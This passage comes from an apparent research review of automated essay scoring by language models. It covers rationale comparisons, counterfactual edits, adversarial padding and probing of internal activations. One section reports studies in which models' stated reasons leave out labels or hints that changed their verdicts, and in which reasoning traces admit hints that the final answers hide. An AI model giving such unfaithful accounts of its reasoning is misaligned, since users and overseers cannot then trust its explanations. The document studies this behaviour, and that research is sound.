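| Ideas | 19% | 44% | 32% |
| Organization | 28% | 28% | 22% |
| Style | 28% | 13% | 33% |
| Conventions | 25% | 15% | 13% |
| All criticism, as a share of the total | 76% | 37% | 58% |

Mathew and colleagues conclude that different models rely on different traits when they assign marks. For GPT-3.5, criticism of conventions was the best single predictor of the mark, followed by criticism of style. For GPT-4.1, the best predictor was praise for ideas, which accounted for 35% of the total. For GPT-5 mini, criticism of style and praise for ideas were about equally important.

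That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because every feature in the proxy model is a count of comments that the scorer itself wrote. A program could mark essays by word count, then add the comment "strong ideas" to long essays and "weak ideas" to short ones. The comments would predict the marks very well, and SHAP would attribute the predictions entirely to ideas. If the programmer replaced "ideas" with "style" in the comments, SHAP would attribute the same predictions entirely to style, although no mark had changed.

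The results therefore show that each model's marks are consistent with its feedback. This consistency matters because a student who gets a low mark with very positive comments would have reason to distrust both. But the results do not show which properties of the essay led to the mark or the comments. A first step would be to check whether essays with more grammatical errors receive more criticism of their grammar.

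Severity could also explain part of the contrast between the models. GPT-3.5 gave mostly low marks on this task, so its feedback may have contained little praise. A type of comment that rarely appears cannot account for much of the variation in marks, and its average SHAP value will be small. The same applies to praise for conventions, which made up no more than 10% of any model's praise.

### Comparing human and machine rationales

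Researchers can also compare the reasons a model and a person give for their marks on the same essay. Hua, Jiao and Song (2025) did this in *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters*, using 30 emails written in Chinese by American college students. Two certified raters marked the emails from 0 to 6, but only the first rater's rationales were available. Seven language models also gave marks and rationales, after receiving the scoring guidelines and marked examples.

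The researchers used a neural network to turn each rationale into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared the lists using cosine similarity, which has a maximum of 1. The table shows the average similarity between each model's rationales and the human rater's, for emails where their marks matched and for emails where they differed by one point.

| Model | QWK with the human rater | Similarity, same mark | Similarity, one point apart |
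|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4 | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.58 (one email) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| o1 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

In Hua and colleagues' results, the rationales for six of the seven models were more similar to the rater's when the marks were one point apart than when they matched. This contradicts the statement in their discussion that rationales were consistently more similar when the marks matched. Similarity was lower when the marks were two points apart, but only 14 comparisons were in that group. GPT-4o agreed best with the rater on marks, as measured by QWK, but its rationales resembled the rater's less than o1's did.

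This may mean that agreement on marks is separate from agreement on reasons, but the measure is too crude to establish it. Before comparing the rationales, the researchers removed common words using a standard Natural Language Toolkit list that includes "not", so "errors do not obscure meaning" and "errors obscure meaning" would have become identical. They also removed all Chinese characters, including any phrases quoted from the student's email. The remaining words probably came mostly from the scoring guidelines, which the rater and the models shared. Without a second person's rationales for comparison, it is also impossible to tell whether 0.60 is high or low.

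### Rubrics written by a model

A model can also write general rules for marking a question instead of explaining each mark. In *Unveiling Scoring Processes*, Wu, Saraf and colleagues (2024) used the open model Mixtral to write rubrics for 12 middle-school science questions. They compared its rules with those of human experts, using another language model to decide which rules had the same meaning. They measured the match with an F1 score, which combines the share of Mixtral's rules that matched a human rule with the share of human rules that Mixtral covered, and is 1 for a perfect match.

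Mixtral's average F1 was 0.66 when it was given rubrics for the other 11 questions as examples. Adding a general description of each grade level raised it to 0.75, although the gain was not statistically significant. Adding up to five student answers with their human grades lowered it to 0.35. Many of the resulting rules only listed keywords. One rule could be met by showing the kinetic energy of water molecules before and after heating, without explaining that heating makes the molecules move faster.

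Wu and colleagues call grading rules based on keywords shortcuts. Students who use the right terms often understand the science, so keywords can predict the grades in a few examples.

Matching a model's rules to human rules is imprecise. In one case, the experts' rule was that air particles in a ball move faster when the ball gets warmer, while Mixtral's was that they move more slowly when it gets colder. Mixtral's rule counted as wrong, though both rules describe the same relationship.

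The researchers then had Mixtral grade 100 student answers to each question using the different rubrics. It was correct 35% of the time without a rubric, 50% with the human rubric and 55% with its own best rubric. Wu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.94 between a rubric's F1 and grading accuracy, but this is a rank correlation over only six conditions, one of which had no rubric. The keyword rubrics, with an F1 of 0.35, still produced 48% accuracy, two points below the human rubrics. Having some rubric clearly helped, but a closer match with human rules made little difference.

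Mixtral wrote the rules in a separate task that asked for a rubric, so these results do not show which rules it follows when it grades without one. Even when the prompt includes a rubric, the model might not apply it as written.

### Reasons that leave out what mattered

An explanation is faithful if it gives the considerations that determined the answer. Researchers can test this by adding something to the prompt that should not affect the answer. If the answer changes, they check whether the explanation mentions the addition.

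*The Silent Judge* (2025) tested language models that chose the better of two texts. The researchers labeled one text as dating from 2025 and the other from 1950, then swapped the labels. On a set of creative writing, the swap shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 16% and Gemini's by 4% in favor of the text labeled as newer. The models' justifications never mentioned the labels. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that open models, such as Llama and Qwen, occasionally acknowledged cues of this kind. Closed models, including Claude and GPT-4o, acknowledged them less often but were no less biased.

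A model can change its explanation without changing its verdict. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had models compare summaries written by language models with summaries from older software. They kept the texts fixed and gave the summaries correct labels, swapped labels or meaningless badges. Both the rankings and the explanations shifted towards the labels. The effect was much smaller when the model first had to write notes on each criterion, with supporting quotations, and then score the summaries from those notes alone. This suggests asking a model for evidence before asking it to mark an essay.

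Some models write out their reasoning before answering, and this reasoning can contain information that the answer omits. *Lie to Me* (2026) gave such models questions with hints that pointed to a particular answer. GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged the hint in 93% of its reasoning traces but in none of its answers. For DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the figures were 98% and 5%. A student who sees only the final feedback could therefore miss a reason that appears in the trace. The exact rates depend on how researchers detect acknowledgments. Two automatic methods in the same study gave overall faithfulness rates of 70% and 83%.

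All of these experiments used labels or hints, which are easier to add and remove than a property of an essay. They show that a model's stated reasons can omit something that changed its answer, but not how often feedback on essays omits the effect of length or spelling. They also don't establish that the reasons given in such feedback are false.

An unfaithful explanation can still suggest what to test. If a model's explanation attributes a low mark to spelling, a researcher can correct the spelling and have the model score the essay again. If the keyword rubrics describe how Mixtral grades, an answer that uses the right terms but says heating slows the molecules down should still get credit. *From Scoring to Explanations* (2026) applies a similar test to ratings of teaching. It ranks the sentences in a lesson transcript by the importance a language model assigns them, then deletes the top-ranked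 ones to see how much the rating changes. It does the same with a SHAP ranking from a trained scorer.

Human raters' reasons need testing too. Seßler and colleagues note that people who mark holistically often rely on implicit criteria that are hard to put into words. A teacher who likes an argument may overlook grammatical errors and sincerely report that the grammar is good, and the residual correlations among Sunkavalli's human raters are consistent with this. A model's rationale could therefore closely resemble a teacher's even if length influenced both marks and neither explanation included it. To test a teacher's claim that spelling lowered a mark, a researcher could correct the spelling and give the original and corrected versions to separate groups of teachers.

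## Experiments that change the essay or the prompt

Researchers can directly test whether spelling affects an essay's mark by correcting the spelling and having the essay marked again. They call the edited version a counterfactual essay, because it represents what the student might have handed in if one property had been different. They then compare the change in the machine's mark with the change in human raters' marks.

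### Length and repeated sentences

Suppose a machine gives marks of 2, 3, 4 and 5 to four essays of 200, 300, 400 and 500 words. A researcher then adds 100 words to each essay by repeating sentences it already contains, and the machine gives the same four marks. Length and marks correlate perfectly before and after the edit, even though adding words didn't raise any essay's mark.

The researcher then makes another set of copies, each with 100 words of new evidence for the argument, and asks human raters to mark all three versions.

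| Added text | Average change in machine mark | Average change in human mark |
|---|---|---|
| 100 words of repetition | 0 | −0.5 |
| 100 words of new evidence | +0.5 | +0.5 |

The correlation shows that longer essays got higher marks. The zero shows that adding repetition doesn't raise the machine's marks, although a reward for length could be cancelling out a penalty for repetition. The bottom row shows that the machine and the raters give the same credit for new evidence. The machine therefore marks repetition half a point less harshly than the raters do. Correlations from the original essays could not reveal this difference.

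Random error in the human marks is less of a problem in these experiments than in a partial correlation, because it makes the average change in marks less precise but doesn't bias it. If each mark has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.6, the error in the difference between two marks has a standard deviation of 0.85, and the average difference over 100 essays has a standard error of 0.085. Different raters should mark the two versions of each essay, since a rater who sees both may guess the purpose of the edit.

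In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) describes a case in which the correlation between length and score may mislead. Six configurations of two language models answered 24 questions from Taiwanese examinations, and each then marked all the answers. For answers to the same question, length and score had a median rank correlation of 0.60 to 0.74, depending on which configuration did the marking. Yet Claude Sonnet 5's answers were 2.3 times as long as GPT-5.6 Luna's and earned almost the same average score (0.875 of full marks against 0.868). Lin concludes that length is a proxy for completeness.

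Lin compared different answers rather than edited versions of the same answer, so Sonnet's answers could have gained from their length and lost as much through weaker content. The correlations may also include a blank answer sheet that Lin used as a check. If they do, a question on which the seven other answers tied would have a rank correlation of 0.58 only because the blank answer was the shortest and scored zero.

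### Early attempts to mislead trained scorers

In *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2002) invited experts in writing, linguistics, testing and software to write essays that e-rater would mark higher or lower than they deserved. Human readers marked the same essays. According to a summary by NCTE, the American association of English teachers, two readers agreed within one point on 92% of the essays, while e-rater and a reader did so on 65%. E-rater's marks were more often too high than too low. Some essays that repeated whole paragraphs got e-rater's top mark of 6 but very low marks from the readers.

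Because human raters also marked the essays, this is strong evidence that e-rater could fail badly. But the experts wrote whole essays instead of editing existing ones, so the results don't isolate the effect of any one property. ETS responded to the research, and later versions of e-rater flag essays of this kind.

Neural scorers had similar weaknesses. Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive*, tested three of them on ASAP essays. A scorer is overstable if large changes to an essay barely affect its mark, and oversensitive if small changes affect it a lot. One scorer's marks changed by less than 1% after the researchers deleted 40% of the words. In another test, adding three words to a 350-word essay changed the predicted mark by 50%. The added words tended to be common in training essays with a particular mark.

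Both results come from a deliberate search for weaknesses. Singla and colleagues deleted the words that an attribution method rated least important to the mark. When an earlier study removed a similar number of words from essays, the same scorer's marks fell by 20%. Singla and colleagues' result therefore shows that the scorer can do without many words if they are selected this way, not that an arbitrary 40% of an essay is irrelevant to it.

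Whether an automated scorer has failed also depends on how people would mark the altered text. Kabra, Bhatia and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems*, asked 200 human raters to score both an original response and an altered one. Few later experiments have people score both versions.

### Eight edits to learners' essays

Wang, Hu and Zhao (2024), in *Beyond Agreement*, based their edits on the criteria in scoring rubrics rather than on ways to fool a scorer. They compared the rubrics of several English tests and found three common criteria: accuracy, complexity of language, and organization. They then made eight edited versions of each test essay from TOEFL11 and ELLIPSE. They used GPT-4 Turbo to correct errors and make the language more complex or simpler, and other software to add errors and move words or sentences.

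The table shows the average change in mark for 1,100 TOEFL11 essays marked from 1 to 5. The researchers trained BERT and RoBERTa on human marks, and prompted GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B to score the essays. All four models are old by current standards.

| Edit | BERT | RoBERTa | GPT-4 Turbo | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct all errors | +1.03 | +0.99 | +0.92 | +0.64 |
| Misspell words | −0.92 | −0.79 | −0.80 | −0.56 |
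| Add subject–verb agreement errors | −0.22 | −0.45 | −0.35 | −0.24 |
| Swap words within sentences | −1.26 | −1.13 | −0.80 | −0.41 |
| Make the language more complex | +0.42 | +0.24 | +0.66 | +1.19 |
| Make the language simpler | −0.69 | −0.35 | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Shuffle sentences within paragraphs | −0.01 | −0.19 | −0.24 | −0.15 |
| Shuffle sentences across the essay | −0.01 | −0.02 | −0.29 | −0.19 |

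BERT's scores hardly changed when an essay's sentences were shuffled, although the rubrics require a logical order. GPT-4's scores changed more, but its QWK with human raters was 0.38, compared with 0.74 for BERT. A trained scorer can be insensitive to sentence order without losing much agreement, because students don't hand in essays with their sentences shuffled.

Wang and colleagues' BERT scorer reacted strongly to swapped words. Singla and colleagues had concluded that neural scorers behave like "bag-of-words" models, which register which words occur but not their order. Such a model would give the same mark after the words were swapped. At least on these essays, the BERT scorer behaved more like a model that registers which sentences occur but not their order.

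A model can remain sensitive to sentence order after learning from human marks. When Wang and colleagues fitted GPT-3.5 to 100 ELLIPSE essays, its QWK rose from 0.40 to 0.63, and its scores still fell by nearly 0.2 points when sentences were shuffled.

The sizes of the score changes don't show how much weight GPT-4 gives each feature, because the edits differ in strength. The software misspelled 30% of the words in half of the sentences, and put agreement errors into half of the sentences. In an essay of ten 20-word sentences, that would make 30 misspellings but only five agreement errors, assuming one per edited sentence. GPT-4 would then have taken off 0.03 points per misspelling and 0.07 per agreement error, although misspelling had the larger total effect.

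Wang and colleagues conclude that language models follow scoring rubrics more fully than BERT and similar scorers do. Their results support this for the direction of the score changes but not for their size, because no human raters scored the edited essays. If human raters would take off a full point for shuffled sentences, GPT-4's reduction of 0.29 would be far too small. The results for complex language are even harder to judge, because some raters might mark down GPT-4's rewriting, which turned one student's plan to open a store into an ambition to "inaugurate my own boutique". Llama's gain of 1.19 points could therefore mean that it gives too much credit for elaborate wording, as the earlier study of Chinese students' essays suggested for Qwen.

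The researchers also asked GPT-4 for feedback on 200 pairs of original and edited ELLIPSE essays. Three annotators tried to detect the edit from the feedback alone. They succeeded for every essay edited to use more complex language, 68% of those with added misspellings and 20% of those with sentences shuffled throughout. The feedback seems more informative about vocabulary and errors than about sentence order, though these rates are rough because there were only about 25 pairs per edit.

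### Padding and off-topic answers in newer systems

Repeating text in an essay still raises the marks that some trained scorers give. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM-based AES* (Ravindran and Choi, 2025) found that a scorer based on the neural network DeBERTa was highly susceptible to duplicated text. The average gain was 0.93 points on a scale from 1 to 6, according to *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026), which repeated the test on a newer kind of system.

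Walsh and Ivan's system uses GPT-5 models to judge whether an answer shows particular skills, such as collaboration. It then combines those judgments using a regression fitted to human marks, so it is a trained scorer whose features come from a language model. The test asks students how they would handle a difficult situation at work or college and is designed not to measure writing quality. Walsh and Ivan edited 545 short answers, which had an average mark of 3.11 out of 5.

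| Edit | Average words | Average mark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 3.11 |
| Repeat the whole answer | 107 | 2.82 |
| Name the skill being tested | 62 | 3.09 |
| Restate the situation | 96 | 3.12 |
| Add a stock sentence about being respectful | 66 | 3.28 |

Restating the situation made answers 77% longer without changing the average mark, and repetition lowered it, so this system doesn't give higher marks for length alone. The stock sentence added far fewer words but raised the average mark by 0.17. It also reduced the standard deviation of the marks from 1.17 to 1.02, which would happen if weak answers gained most. A student with a weak answer might benefit from memorizing such a sentence.

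The contrast with DeBERTa doesn't prove that language models have solved the problem of padding. Ravindran and Choi tested essays, while these answers averaged 54 words, so short that a reader can hardly miss repetition. Walsh and Ivan's regression also used judgments about skills, which repetition should not improve, whereas DeBERTa learned only from the essays and their marks.

Walsh and Ivan tested off-topic content by changing the questions and keeping the answers the same. Answers averaged 1.69 when paired with a question about a different skill and 2.38 when paired with another question about the same skill. The answers' linguistic features did not change, so the drop in scores must come from how the answers related to the question or to the skill being judged. A feature profile computed from the answers alone could not show this. The test also exposed a weakness, since answers to the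 wrong question about the right skill kept about two-thirds of their marks above the minimum score of 1.

### Errors and style

The same system's marks fell only slightly until spelling errors were very common. Walsh and Ivan randomly changed, deleted or inserted characters at rates from 5% to 50%. At 30%, roughly five out of six five-letter words would contain an error, yet the average mark fell only from 3.11 to 2.98. It fell to 2.24 at 40% and 1.70 at 50%, when many answers were close to unreadable.

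Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, found that prompted scorers were much less tolerant. They wrote 20 short argumentative essays and made three altered versions of each, which were meant to keep the same content. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B marked them from 1 to 10, with explicit instructions to ignore grammar, spelling and informal language.

| Altered version | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
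|---|---|---|
| Grammar, spelling and punctuation errors | −0.60 | −0.30 |
| Non-native phrasing | −1.35 | −0.90 |
| Informal language | −1.90 | −1.20 |

All six reductions were statistically significant. Because the models gave whole-number marks, the published averages and effect sizes show how the reductions were distributed. Llama took one point off 12 of the 20 essays for errors and nothing off the other eight. For informal language, at least 16 essays lost exactly two points.

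Jadhav and colleagues describe the effect of informal language on Llama's marks as very large, with a Cohen's d of 4.25. Walsh and Ivan report a d of −0.24 for repeated answers, but the two values are not directly comparable. Jadhav and colleagues divide the average change by the standard deviation of the changes, which is small if every essay loses about the same amount. Walsh and Ivan's figures are consistent with dividing by the standard deviation of the marks instead. It is safer to compare the changes in marks, after allowing for the different marking scales.

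Telling the models to ignore style didn't eliminate its effect. Jadhav and colleagues infer that prompting can't remove the bias, but they didn't test a prompt without the instruction, so the instruction may have reduced the penalty. Informal wording may also have made some arguments less precise. The same kinds of edits had little effect in mathematics and programming, where an answer's correctness is easier to separate from its wording. This may be because the models judge such answers more fairly, or because nearly all the answers were already getting top marks.

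To test the effect of vocabulary, Walsh and Ivan had GPT-5 mini rewrite answers at different reading levels, measured by sentence length and syllables per word. Lowering the average level from grade 10.5 to grade 3.2 reduced the mark by 0.22 points, and raising it to grade 13.2 added 0.11. Both changes are small, and lost content could account for some of the reduction, because the simplest versions were also 12 words shorter.

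### Putting features in the prompt

Researchers can also keep the essay the same and change the prompt. Hou, Ciuba and Li (2025), in *Improve LLM-based Automatic Essay Scoring with Linguistic Features*, computed ten features of each essay and listed them in the prompt. The features included the number of words, sentences, nouns and long words, so most of them rise with essay length. The researchers also told the model that higher values typically mean a higher score.

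With the features, the average QWK of Mistral 7B, a small open model, rose from 0.454 to 0.492 over the eight ASAP tasks. It improved on five tasks and got worse on three. The largest gain was on Task 1, from 0.254 to 0.423. On ELLIPSE, which Hou and colleagues had not used to develop the prompt, QWK rose from 0.454 to 0.468. GPT-4's average on ASAP fell slightly, from 0.499 to 0.488.

Mistral may have been using length even before the prompt supplied it. A prompt can raise a model's correlation with human raters by changing the weight the model gives to a feature it already uses. Suppose the raters give equal weight to argument and length, two features that are uncorrelated and equally variable. A model that gives argument three times as much weight as length will correlate with the raters at 0.89. If the prompt makes it weight the two equally, the correlation will rise to 1.

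The prompt also included advice on how to use the numbers, which could have raised QWK just by changing the severity or spread of the marks. To separate these explanations, researchers could give the model the numbers without the advice, the advice without the numbers, or numbers taken from a different essay. If false word counts raised or lowered the marks, the model would be using the numbers themselves. To find out whether the model responded to length before it was given the numbers, researchers would need to change the length of the essays and use the original prompt.

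Lin removed information from the prompt. On 12 of the examination questions, removing the marking criteria but keeping the official answer barely changed the agreement between the models, with the intraclass correlation going from 0.88 to 0.89. Removing the official answer too lowered it to 0.63 and raised the average score by 7.4% of full marks. The models therefore seem to have relied much more on the official answer than on the criteria. This is only weak evidence about essays, which have no official answer in these examinations. The models gave the essays nearly the same scores whatever the prompt contained.

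### When an edit changes more than its target

When a language model rewrites a text, it usually changes many features at once. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) measured 13 markers of style in 300 personal narratives before and after GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro revised them. A general request to improve the text changed all 13 markers significantly for every model. More specific instructions reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. In Wang and colleagues' example, the request for simpler language also changed "high branded shoes" to "popular shoes", which altered the content of the business plan.

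Wang and colleagues checked their edits with a measure of similarity in meaning that has a maximum of 1. On TOEFL11, corrected essays averaged 0.94 and essays with more complex language averaged 0.76. GPT-4 corrected errors before making the language simpler or more complex. The paper's formula compares each edited essay with the original, but the reported error counts suggest that the simpler and more complex versions were compared with the corrected essay. If they were compared with the original, the gain attributed to complex language includes a gain from correcting errors.

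Narrower edits can have side effects too. In one example from Huang and colleagues, who used degraded essays to study a model's internal activations, an edit meant to affect only spelling and punctuation also removed capital letters at the start of sentences. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026), replacing words with synonyms harmed a model's grading of short answers more than adding typing errors did. But some replacements changed the meaning or broke the grammar, so the model may have been right to reject those answers.

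Researchers can check the edited texts and discard the failures. *Content vs. Form* (2026) did this in a study of essays by students from different social backgrounds. A language model rewrote each essay in the style of different score levels on the SAT, an American college entrance test, and a second language-model step flagged rewrites that altered the content. This check could miss the same changes that the rewriter failed to avoid, so people should inspect a sample. A neutral paraphrase is also a useful control. If it raises the mark by 0.3 and a paraphrase with richer vocabulary raises it by 0.5, only 0.2 can be credited to the vocabulary.

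Shuffling sentences avoids some of these problems because it leaves every word count the same, as *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (2026) points out. But it also separates pronouns from the nouns they refer to and produces essays that no student would write. How a scorer treats such essays may not predict how it treats an ordinary essay whose second paragraph should have come first. Random character errors have the same drawback because students misspell words in more predictable ways, so Walsh and Ivan regard their spelling test as a worst case.

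None of the experiments by Wang, Walsh or Jadhav and their colleagues includes human marks for the edited texts, so they can show that an edit changes a machine's mark but not whether people would respond in the same way. For spelling, Walsh and Ivan cite a 2018 study by Choi and Cho, in which trained human raters gave quite different marks to texts with and without errors. If raters of the skills test behaved similarly, the GPT-5 system would be following the test's instructions more closely than they do.

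## Evidence from inside the model

Adding spelling errors to an essay and rescoring it can show that the errors lower its score, but not whether the model represents spelling separately or has a single estimate of quality that errors reduce. To investigate this, researchers examine the model's activations, the numbers passed between its layers.

### Activations, probes and steering

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, which every layer updates with information from other tokens. When the model is asked to mark an essay, the list for the last token before the mark can therefore contain information about the whole essay.

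Real lists of activations contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show how the methods work. Suppose the first is the essay's length in hundreds of words, the second is how many well-supported reasons it gives, and the model's mark is 1 plus the second. An essay with 400 words and two well-supported reasons has activations of (4, 2) and gets a mark of 3.

A probe is a simple model, often a linear regression, that predicts a property of the text from the activations. In this example, a probe could recover the word count exactly by multiplying the first number by 100, even though length has no effect on the mark. Steering, which means changing the activations and observing the output, shows this. Adding 1 to the first number leaves the mark at 3, while adding 1 to the second raises it to 4.

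A real network may spread a property over many activations, so researchers look for a direction, which is a pattern of changes across all of them. One method takes the average activations for essays with the property and subtracts the average for essays without it. If the activations average (5, 3) for well-spelled essays and (2, −1) for badly spelled ones, the difference is (3, 4), or (0.6, 0.8) when scaled to a length of 1. To steer the model, researchers add a multiple of this direction to its activations. They compare two directions by their cosine similarity.

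### Information that a network carries without using

A probe can succeed by learning the task itself, even if the network does not represent the property. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, demonstrated this with ELMo, an early language model. They trained probes to identify each word's part of speech from ELMo's activations. As a control, they trained probes to predict labels that they had randomly assigned to every word in the vocabulary. ELMo could not represent these labels, so a probe could predict them only by memorizing which label went with which word.

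A linear probe got 97.2% of the real labels right and 71.2% of the random ones. A more flexible probe, with a hidden layer, got 97.3% and 92.8%. The flexible probe's accuracy on the real labels is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo, even though it was slightly higher.

Researchers who probe essay scorers often shuffle the marks among the essays as a control. This shows whether a probe does better than chance, but not what information it uses. If human marks correlate with word count at 0.70, a probe that uses only length can explain 49% of their variance. Researchers therefore also need to compare the probe's performance with that of length and other simple features.

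Even if a network represents a property, that property may not affect its output. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested this in *Amnesic Probing* (2020) by removing information from the neural network BERT. They trained a linear probe to detect a grammatical property, deleted the directions the probe used, and repeated the process until new probes did barely better than always guessing the most common answer. Then they measured how well BERT could still predict words. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

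| Property removed | Accuracy of the original probe | Word prediction before removal | After removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 categories) | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Whether a word starts a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Probes could detect both part-of-speech and phrase information in BERT, but when the words it had to predict were visible, only removing the part-of-speech information made its predictions worse. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used the phrase information in an earlier layer. When they hid the words, removing the phrase information lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.9%. Removing one property can also remove other information that correlates with it, which would be a particular problem with essays, where length, vocabulary and errors are correlated.

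These results explain why Kwako and Ormerod could predict English-learner status from their scorer's internal representation of some essays but could not tell whether that status affected the marks.

### What probes find in essay scorers

In *Towards Extracting and Understanding the Implicit Rubrics*, Fiacco, Adamson and Rosé (2023) examined four trained scorers, one each for organization, main idea, support and language. All four were versions of Longformer, a neural network for long texts. The researchers found groups of neurons whose activations rose and fell together, then correlated these groups with features of the essays.

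The matches partly fit the traits being scored. Measures of rhetorical structure, such as whether one clause gives evidence for another, made up 41% of the organization scorer's matches and 23% of the main idea scorer's. Lists of related words made up 26% of the language scorer's matches and 13% of the organization scorer's. But all four scorers also had groups that correlated with simple statistics, most clearly the number of paragraphs, even though the researchers had tried to weaken the association between length and marks in the training essays.

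Fiacco and colleagues counted any correlation above 0.2 as a match. Their comparison of the language and support scorers used only 72 essays, with 38 groups of neurons and 38 groups of features, so chance alone would produce about 130 correlations of that size. Their largest comparison used 407 essays, where chance would produce fewer than one.

The matches can also be confounded, like any other correlation. Several groups of neurons seemed to track the ethnic and economic makeup of students' schools, but some essay prompts came only from certain schools, so the neurons were more likely responding to the topic. Nor does a strong match with a feature mean that the feature has much to do with the mark. Another group correlated at 0.75 with a mixture of length and sentence statistics, but at only −0.13 with the main idea scorer's marks.

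General language models also carry information about essay quality, even when they haven't been fitted to human marks. *Activations as Features* (Chi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) asked six open models to evaluate each trait on the eight ASAP tasks. The researchers trained linear probes to predict the human marks on seven tasks, then tested them on the eighth. The average QWK was 0.65 for both Qwen3-8B and Llama 2 7B. This figure is too favorable because the researchers trained a separate probe for each attention head (1,024 in Llama 2) and reported the one that did best on the test essays. They acknowledge that their results therefore don't show an improvement over existing scorers.

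Chi and colleagues then gave Llama 2 the essay without the essay prompt or any instruction to evaluate it. The average QWK fell from 0.65 to 0.53. The instruction seems to change what the model computes, but much of the information is present even when the model isn't asked for a mark, so a probe's success doesn't by itself show that the information contributes to scoring.

The researchers also calculated a direction for each trait from essays with high and low human marks. In five of the eight tasks, the directions for different traits had an average cosine similarity above 0.8 in all three models they compared. This doesn't show that the models confuse the traits, because if the same essays get high human marks for both organization and grammar, the two directions will be similar however the model represents those traits.

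In *From Texts to Scores*, Zuo, You and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence in eight models and three essay collections, two in English and one in Portuguese. Information about quality emerged gradually across layers, and probes partly transferred to new essay prompts. Nonlinear probes did only marginally better than linear ones, and not consistently. This is better evidence of a linear representation than Chi and colleagues' result, in which nonlinear probes did worse. A nonlinear probe can closely approximate a linear one, so a worse result suggests overfitting or a problem with training.

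Zuo and colleagues also identified individual neurons whose activations correlated strongly with essay scores and whose behavior was sensitive to targeted intervention. For longer essays, more of these neurons were in deeper layers. Unlike correlation, intervening on a neuron can show whether it affects the score, but it doesn't show which feature of the essay the neuron responds to. A neuron that raises scores could respond to argument, vocabulary or length.

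Comparing probes with a model that has only surface features can narrow down the possibilities. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan, 2026) made this comparison for language learners' texts in seven languages. On texts from the collections used for training, the probes reached a QWK of about 0.7 and did substantially better than the surface-feature model. They did not generalize to other collections, so they may have relied partly on cues specific to one collection, such as its topics, instead of a general representation of proficiency.

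### Twenty-five models and six criteria

Huang and colleagues tested whether a model's representations of separate criteria affect its marks. They used 25 open base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions, with between 0.13 and 10.3 billion parameters. They used 75 responses from BESTEP, an English test for college students in Taiwan, each with one overall human mark.

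The researchers asked each model for a mark and recorded the probability it gave each possible digit. If a model gave a probability of 0.2 to a 3, 0.5 to a 4 and 0.3 to a 5, its expected mark would be 4.1. With expected marks, researchers can detect changes too small to alter the digit the model would write.

They first trained probes to predict the human marks from each layer's activations and tested each probe on a response left out of its training. The table gives the average R² at each model's best layer and the number of models that did better than chance.

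| Task | Responses | Average words | Average R² at the best layer | Models better than chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 21 | 47 | 0.43 | 9 of 25 |
| Email expressing an opinion | 24 | 117 | 0.63 | 22 of 25 |
| Essay | 30 | 214 | 0.77 | 25 of 25 |

The R² values are somewhat too high because they are not corrected for choosing the best layer, although the significance test is. The researchers also don't compare the probes with a prediction from word count, so some of the 0.77 could come from length.

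Much of this information apparently doesn't reach the models' marks. An R² of 0.77 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.88, while the models' own marks correlated with the human marks at a median of 0.41. The comparison is rough because the 0.41 covers all three tasks, and because the probes, unlike the models, were fitted to human marks. But the information also faded towards the end of the network. The last layer's R² was typically about two-thirds of the best layer's, and in 14 of the 75 combinations of model and task, predictions from the last layer were worse than guessing the average mark.

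To find a direction for each criterion, Huang and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B rewrite 26 high-scoring responses, making each one worse on a single criterion at a time. Two trained raters independently compared each of the 104 altered responses with its original and correctly identified which criterion had changed. The direction for grammar, for example, is the average activation of the originals minus that of the versions with worse grammar.

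The criteria had partly separate directions in the emails and essays. After a correction for noise, the cosine similarity was 0.49 between grammar and vocabulary, 0.39 between grammar and cohesion, and −0.10 between grammar and the relevance of the argument. In the short answers, grammar and spelling had a similarity of 1.00, but side effects of the edits, such as the lost capital letters mentioned earlier, could explain this.

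### Steering towards the matching criterion

The main experiment added these directions to the models' activations. For a response with poor grammar, for example, the researchers added the grammar direction and recorded the change in the expected mark, then did the same with the vocabulary direction. They reasoned that if the model treated grammar as a separate feature, adding the grammar direction should raise the mark more.

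Pushing the matching direction raised the mark by 0.17 to 0.36 points on average for five of the six criteria. Pushing a different direction raised it almost as much. Over 74,304 paired comparisons, the matching direction raised the mark by 0.0074 points more than a different one, or 1.7% of its average effect. The 95% confidence interval was 0.0036 to 0.0117, far below the 0.05 points that Huang and colleagues had set as a meaningful difference.

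The exception was the relevance of the argument. Its direction was among the most separate, but pushing it had no detectable effect on the mark (−0.08, confidence interval −0.20 to 0.02). The scorer may represent this criterion without using it, although the direction came from only 12 pairs of essays.

Noise in the directions, or overlap between them, could have hidden a larger advantage. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison in several ways.

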